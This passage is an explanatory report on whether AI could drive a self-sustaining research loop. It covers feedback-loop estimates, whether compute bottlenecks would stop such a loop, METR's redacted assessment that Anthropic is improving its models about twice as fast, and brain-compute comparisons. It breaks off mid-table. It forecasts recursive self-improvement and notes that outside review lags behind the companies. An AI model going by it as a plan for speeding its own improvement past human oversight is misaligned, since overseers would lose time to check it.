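Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining, with AI systems that help researchers but don't replace them. They divide the loop into three links: how much more efficient software becomes when research effort grows, how much more capable the models become as a result, and how much those models then add to research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its result for a 1% change in its cause. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three strengths is greater than 1.

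They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents became available, the figure has been about 9%. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the 4 times required for a self-sustaining loop.

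At 9%, the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each improvement leads to others worth about 60% as much, these lead to others worth 36%, and so on, so the eventual total is about two and a half times the original improvement. That is a large gain for a company that keeps adding chips and staff, but with both fixed, progress would gradually slow down.

The 9% figure is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could be far from the true value. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation tentative, but they find that the figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their findings are compatible with Forethought's forecast, which starts from AI systems that do all the research themselves.

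A self-sustaining loop might also improve only some abilities. The loop needs AI to keep getting better at finding more efficient algorithms, and a program can often check whether a new algorithm works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress could be very fast in algorithms, coding and parts of mathematics, but slower elsewhere for lack of suitable data.

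## Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. If OpenAI had set aside half of its fleet at the end of 2025, about 850,000 H100-equivalents, for experiments, a thousand human researchers would have had 850 chips each, but a million AI researchers would have had only 0.85 each. The largest trial Meta ran to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B took 10^22 FLOP, or about 7,900 chip-hours at 35% utilisation. Repeating it would take nine hours on 850 chips and more than a year on 0.85 of a chip. The AI researchers could pool their chips, but most would then have to wait for the results of other researchers' experiments.

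The most serious objection to a self-sustaining loop on existing chips is probably that experiments would run short of computing power. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, but once they have cut out the waste, the number of chips limits how fast they can progress. New ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

### How high the ceiling is

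Economists make the objection precise with a production function, a formula for how much output a given amount of each input yields. The usual one here is:

output = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, a is the weight of compute, and output is the pace of software progress. C, L and output are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If C stays at 1, output can never exceed a^(1/ρ). With equal weights, that ceiling is 2 times today's pace at an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 32 times at 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

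| Research labour, compared with today | Pace at elasticity 0.5 | Pace at 0.83 | Pace at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling |

A ceiling of 2 on the speed-up in software progress would rule out an explosion, while a ceiling of 32 would allow a year's worth of progress in under two weeks, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

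According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. Epoch AI has used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 5, to argue that an explosion would soon stop.

The equal weights are only an assumption. If companies divide their money sensibly, the weight of compute is roughly its current share of research spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI article, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that this share is 59% to 75%. If the weight is two-thirds, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6.

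A fixed supply of chips can also stop the acceleration even if it sets no ceiling on research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, and compute makes up two-thirds of the input, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the returns to research, r, to a third of their estimates, which puts all of them below the 1 needed for acceleration. Forethought made a much smaller allowance for the growth in compute in its forecast, lowering r only from 4 to 3.

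### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies instead of using an estimate from factories. In their model, if the elasticity is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it is below 1, research effort hits the ceiling, and endless acceleration is possible only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. They find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

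The study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace employees with compute will buy much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response. When relative wages double, an elasticity of 0 means compute per employee stays the same, 1 means it doubles and 2 means it quadruples.

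The first model gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. The two would then be strong substitutes, and enough AI researchers could make up for a fixed number of chips. The second model assumes that researchers learn from experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so progress depends on how many such experiments a company can run. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

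The two models give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. The first uses the price of a FLOP, which fell sharply compared with wages while companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are switching to it, so the first model implies that compute can substitute for labor. The second uses the price of an experiment the size of the largest training runs, which rose because those runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest run becomes four times as big, an experiment of that size costs twice as much. In this model, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

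The data are too thin to choose between the models, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. (The dates that Whitfill and Wu list add up to 25.) The companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Because the method uses only changes, the results would be unaffected if the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but they could be distorted if the true ratio changed over time. This is a bigger problem for the second model, which is meant to measure the effect of the number of frontier-sized experiments, because a constant ratio means that this number never changed. The second model fits the data almost perfectly, partly because training compute appears on both sides of its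 equation.

The other figures are also rough. The staff counts include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the chips each company used are partly guessed.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. The second model's result stayed near zero or below it. The first model's result fell to 1.49 for the years from 2020, with a margin of error that easily includes 1, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. This might matter little in practice, since with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is more than 300.

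Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

### Replies to the objection

Forethought argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment takes. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Because both inputs grow together, how well one can replace the other no longer matters. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the loop would then accelerate whenever r is above 1, without the threefold cut to r.

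This reply fails if only experiments near the size of the largest run are informative. The largest run uses the better algorithms too, so an experiment with a hundredth of its compute is still only a hundredth of its size. Forethought answers that experiments near the size of the largest run have become much rarer over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, unless the growth of the runs itself produced much of the measured progress.

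Researchers may also be able to learn enough from small experiments, as Meta did when it chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could design more informative trials and stop the hopeless ones early. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. If that is right, better judgement alone could take a company well past the ceiling of 2. But only eight people were surveyed, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgement by giving up on ideas after small, weak tests.

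Forethought also distrusts the estimates from other industries. They usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also tend to cover short periods, and the measured elasticity is closer to 1 over longer ones, when companies have time to find ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That is speculative, since they would have to run experiments to find out which new ways of working were good.

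With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers would gain nothing by doing an experiment's arithmetic themselves, the most extreme way to substitute their work for chips, because the researchers run on chips too. It would also be extremely wasteful, since a large model performs billions of FLOP to write a single token.

Forethought expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, a range it inferred partly from an intuition about the ceiling. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, it finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather doubtful. It expects compute to hold back an explosion only in its later stages, since elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give similar results at first. But in the table, the pace at 0.83 is only a third of the pace at 1 once labour has grown 1,000-fold. Forethought tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements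 alone will be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within one year.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers evidence that larger runs produced much of the past progress. The team, based mainly at MIT, wanted to know which inventions had made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without each invention and compared the compute needed to reach the same prediction error.

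Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

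Most of the difference disappeared when the team looked at how the gains changed with the size of the training run. Within the range they tested, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs, that advantage is 352-fold. A later change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and it also helps more in larger runs. All other changes together gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, and the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

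A developer that invented nothing after switching to transformers but kept buying chips would therefore have seen its advantage over the LSTM grow every year. The usual method would count this growth as progress in algorithms, but the growth would stop if the number of chips were fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that, if so, past estimates of r would be too high for a project that can't get more chips.

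The evidence for this is indirect. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the figures for large runs are extrapolated far beyond the data. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have brought much of the progress since 2023.

In their study of 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve at the same rate for training runs of every size, and say they lack the data to test this. On that assumption, if training runs stopped growing, better methods alone would keep ability rising at about half the speed they measured for the leading models, though the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths. But the people who found those methods had a growing supply of compute for their experiments.

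Progress on existing chips is still possible even if some gains depend on size. A leading laboratory already trains at a very large scale, so if its AI researchers found something as good as the transformer, it could get most of the benefit immediately. They would first have to notice it, which is harder if it helps mainly in large runs. Still, the MIT team detected the transformer's growing advantage by training only small models of several sizes and comparing the slopes. This supports Forethought's view that small experiments can reveal a lot. But the team knew in advance which invention had succeeded, while a laboratory would have to make the same comparison for hundreds of ideas, most of them worthless.

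### Experiments that could decide the matter

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and that new experiments would now be more useful. One of their proposals is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most compute to the people and ideas they already think are best. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements that also worked in larger runs, labour would be a good substitute for compute. If they found hardly any, the ceiling on what extra labour could achieve would probably be low.

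A second proposal is to take methods that work in small training runs and test them in much larger ones. If most of them still worked, AI researchers could do much of their testing in small runs. A third is to measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most of the progress came from data.

Only a few companies could convincingly test whether methods work at the frontier, because the test needs enough compute for a frontier training run. The results of these experiments might also not apply to a research workforce thousands of times larger than today's. One reader objected that it would be more useful to study what prevents AI from doing the research, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples or continuing to learn while it works. That is a different question, since a laboratory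 could make progress on it and still run short of compute for experiments.

AI companies probably already have some of the evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. Several years of these figures would replace the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

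### If the supply of chips stops growing quickly

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post about recursive self-improvement (RSI), assumes that computing power limits the process and works out how long it could last. The author expects AI systems that can build their own successors between 2028 and 2032. These systems would think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but learn slowly, because they would acquire difficult new skills only when the next model was trained, which takes weeks or months. Removing the human researchers wouldn't speed this up much, because most of the time is spent waiting for the chips.

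More chips would shorten the wait, but the author expects their supply to grow much more slowly after about 2028. Chip factories depend on skilled workers and a limited number of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. By about 2032, many new chips would only replace old ones going out of use. For example, if chips last five years, and yearly additions grow 2.5-fold a year until 2028 and then stay level, the total would still triple from 2028 to 2032 before it stopped growing.

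After that, progress would depend on robots. In the post's timeline, AI makes robots widely useful by 2030–2034, and industry spends three to five years switching to making them. Robots then build more robots and more chip factories. If their output doubles every year, it grows about 1,000-fold in ten years, and by 2044–2050 a new model takes a thousandth of the time. Takeoff, the start of a software explosion, would follow soon afterwards if it hadn't happened already.

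The author presents 2050 as roughly the latest likely date, not as a forecast. The author accepts that someone could discover a much better learning method at any time, after which existing chips would be more than enough, and gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. So the twenty years in the title apply only if AI systems that are very good at research find nothing fundamentally new for more than a decade.

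The assumption about chips is plausible but uncertain. By Epoch AI's figures, growth in new capacity has slowed since 2023 but is still very fast. In the comments, one reader argued that chip makers would respond to a shortage by building more factory space, and that Google and Chinese companies would add to the supply. The author replied that the shortage would be in ultraviolet machines rather than buildings, that transistors hardly shrink any more, and that newer manufacturing processes need more machine time per wafer.

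Slower chip growth delays takeoff only if software can't make up for it. One commenter said software can't, because more than 90% of algorithmic progress follows from growth in compute. That is close to the MIT team's 88%, but their figure covers only pre-training up to 2023. More efficient training could still shorten each round without new chips. The post therefore describes what might happen if there is a compute bottleneck, but doesn't give an independent reason to expect one.

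The later parts of the argument are weaker. With 1,000 times as many chips, one training run wouldn't be 1,000 times as fast. Each step in training Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds. To train it 1,000 times as fast, a company would have to finish each step in six milliseconds, including the exchange of results between thousands of chips, or use far fewer steps. The extra chips would be more useful for running many experiments at once. The robot industry's growth rate is also a guess. Some commenters expected investors to start building robots in large numbers before AI made them profitable, which would bring the dates forward by a few years. But if output doubled every two years instead of every year, the 1,000-fold increase would take twenty years, and the latest date would move to almost 2060.

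## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Estimates of the returns to research rely on data from years when people did nearly all the work. In 2026 Anthropic let staff of METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, look for the feedback loop inside the company. They studied its internal records from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

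### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw figures that AI companies normally keep secret. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduces METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR's team often and collected much of the data. Anthropic kept back a few items it considered too sensitive.

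Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's own scores for them.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale, and the spacing of that scale depends partly on the analyst's assumptions. With other assumptions about difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

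When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests the difference may arise because the older figures for Anthropic are too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The unreleased models make a large difference to the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once when Claude Mythos appeared and then continued at its old speed. The unreleased models make a lasting change in speed more plausible. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic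 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders who can see only released models would have missed part of the change.

METR's overall estimate of "around twice" also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the estimate.

### How much of the change is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Even if that is right, AI's contribution could be modest or very large, depending on how much the pace has increased. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI adds 0.8 and other causes add 0.2. AI adds only 0.24 if the present pace is 1.3, and 1.6 if it is 3. These figures leave out whatever help researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025.

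The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest. New training methods can also raise the pace without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't explain the rise after October 2025, but they show that a new method can have an effect of this size.

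METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. But Anthropic was still adding chips throughout the period, and it needed many of them to run the AI systems that helped its researchers. So the assessment is evidence that AI can speed up research at a company with a growing supply of chips, but it doesn't show how much AI would have sped up research there if the supply had been fixed.

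Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more of them. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published five months earlier, which said Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals.

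METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a serious limit from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is some of the best available evidence on whether experiments will run short of chips, since METR could see a laboratory's figures instead of inferring them from wages and press reports. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so economists can't use it to choose between models like those of Whitfill and Wu.

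### Redactions and other weaknesses

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could say where material had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

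Brinsa objects most strongly to the delay and the secrecy. A new model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only about the previous generation. If each generation takes less time to build than the last, outside reviewers will have less time to react, and a review that appears months later may cover a model the company has already replaced.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would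 publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The argument about helping competitors is reasonable, since knowing which methods work can save them a lot of experimenting. But it only justifies keeping the details from the public and other companies. A government could read the full report without publishing it, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to demand it from Anthropic.

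The measure also has limits. The AECI covers tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers, which are the tasks AI systems improve on most easily. The best models already get almost everything right on some of its benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains. METR says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But its estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further, as Infobae notes.

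METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. METR also acknowledges that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

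Some of these problems may be smaller next time. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The employees may publish assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Redacting those architecture details could still hide part of what drives the acceleration.

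The timing of the November report raises another doubt. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. The company would gain if investors believed its products were improving quickly. But McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year, and in August the company had publicly given a lower figure than METR's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for the industry to slow down in September, and critics can now reply that his own company is accelerating. The share sale is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is wrong, though it is a good reason to want the hidden evidence checked.

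### Anthropic's own estimates of its pace

According to Anthropic's public risk report in August, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

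These are the main estimates from the second half of 2026:

| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | less than 2 |
| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 |
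| METR, index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement for October | about 2 |

Anthropic's August statement covered only how much AI speeds up research, while METR's overall figure includes every cause of faster progress. If progress is twice as fast overall and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast, which is still "not yet" a factor of 2. So the figures are closer than the headlines suggest. The more important difference is that Anthropic's public wording sounded like a firm ceiling, while the private report presented a factor of 2 as well within reach.

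Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, so a small difference in the estimate can have practical consequences. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, went further and said that the company seemed to have crossed it.

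METR had criticised an earlier version of the same argument in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was that a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself, and by October METR thought something like this was happening.

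In August, AI did 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from under 1% in February 2026. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". The increase is impressive, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the progress. If the 26% consists mostly of routine tasks, people could still be making nearly all the important decisions. METR found that AI hardly ever makes major contributions alone, which suggests that much of the 26% is routine.

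### Code and reported productivity

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. It also says that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated what this means for research. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had made a researcher more than twice as productive. For comparison, if research output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double research output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The assumption that the new code is as concise as the old is easy to doubt, because AI systems can write long programs for tasks that a person would have done in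 a few lines or not bothered to do.

Anthropic's staff report even larger gains. In informal polls taken by emoji vote on the messaging service Slack, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Even if each person's 12-fold gain is accurate, the company might improve its models only about twice as fast. Suppose people's work takes up half the time needed to produce a better model, and waiting for chips takes up the other half. Making the work 12 times as fast would cut the total time to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of what it was, so models would improve about 1.85 times as fast. A formula from the debate over compute bottlenecks gives a similar answer. If compute makes up two-thirds of the input to research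 and the elasticity of substitution is 1, multiplying labour by 12 multiplies research effort by 12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3. Both calculations use rough assumptions, so their agreement with METR's estimate could be a coincidence, but they show that the polls and the estimate could both be right.

There are also good reasons to think the staff are exaggerating. In April, Anthropic reported a 4-fold productivity gain from an earlier Mythos model. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, if this applied to all the technical staff's work, the company would gain as much from AI as it would if every technical employee worked four times as fast without it, including at thinking, writing and meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. Staff may instead be thinking of the tasks for which they use AI most, or counting work they would never have done without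 it.

METR (2026) found lower figures in a survey of AI users published in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed rises more than value when the extra work is less useful. When METR asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected this multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR has some doubts about the size of these gains. Still, their direction agrees with the other evidence, and a steady rise from 1.3 to 2.5 is much less dramatic than the results of Anthropic's polls.

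### What people expect next

The METR report led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner. Some had expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz says progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. He says full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, by what he calls a naive extrapolation, but accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

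Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The result depends heavily on the curve. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which often describes how a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 50% in October 2026. The last part of the work may take much longer than either curve suggests, because people are likely to keep the tasks that AI does worst. Anthropic says Claude is weak at one of these, choosing what to work on.

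OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning is March 2028, close to the mid-2028 extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite in their September paper. Both dates are for AI that does research, and meeting them wouldn't mean that progress would keep accelerating on existing chips. METR's estimate of a doubling is consistent with the paper's judgement that AI's help was still below the level needed for an explosion, because a company can double its pace without reaching a self-sustaining loop.

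Revenue is one indicator of AI progress, since customers pay for what models can do in practice, but its recent growth doesn't confirm that research has accelerated. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if each company had kept growing at the same rate.

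Naam gives the strongest recent argument for a slower forecast. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizons would predict. His comparison of growth rates is more persuasive than his comparison of task lengths. If OpenAI's experts are ten times as fast as METR's contractors, tasks will look shorter at OpenAI, but the length that agents can complete should still grow at the same rate.

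Naam and METR could both be right. A company's models might improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks while its agents make slow progress on messy ones. The two also studied different companies, and Naam used almost no data from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable figures. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, so a few more months of OpenAI's figures could change the conclusion considerably.

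## Whether a small team with few chips could do it

The strong version of the claim is that a small team could build a self-improving AI with a tiny fraction of a leading laboratory's chips. The best argument for this is the human brain, which can do AI research on about 20 watts. Epoch AI's count of the world's chips implies that one H100-equivalent uses about 670 watts, as much as 33 brains. If a computer could learn and think as efficiently as a brain, a few racks of chips would be plenty.

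### How fast a brain computes

The funder Open Philanthropy published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a long study of how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task a person can do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the study.

His main method counts the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the steps. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to work out what one spike does to the next neuron, and Carlsmith allows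 up to 100 in case the truth is more complicated:

lowest: 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second

highest: 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP per second

He thinks this range probably also covers learning, though he is less sure of that. His central figure is 10^15, which he considers more likely than not to be enough. That is about the peak speed of one H100.

Other methods give similar or higher answers. One starts from an image-recognition program that needs 10^10 FLOP per second to process ten images a second, roughly a person's pace. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that recognising images uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully matching people at it would take 100 times the program's computing. That makes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Scaling up from neural-network models of the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20, but he trusts this estimate less. He puts the chance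 that the task needs more than 10^21 at under 10%.

These are all estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* points out that the brain had to run on very little power and fit through a birth canal, so parts of its design may have nothing to do with intelligence. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* uses a much wider range, 10^12 to 10^28, and concludes that comparisons with the brain are too uncertain to use for forecasting AI.

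Carlsmith stresses that a computer needs more than speed. One H100 might be fast enough to match the brain, but storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. Chips also reach their peak speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the brain's sparse, scattered signals suit such chips badly. So "one H100 per brain" is probably optimistic unless somebody finds a more compact design.

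### A lifetime of learning

Carlsmith's figure is for running a mind that already exists. To estimate training, the simplest method is to add up everything a brain computes while a person grows up and learns. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. The answer changes enormously with the assumed speed of the brain (the last two columns assume 35% utilisation):

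| Brain's speed, FLOP per second | Lifetime total, FLOP | Compared with GPT-4's training | H100s needed for 90 days | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
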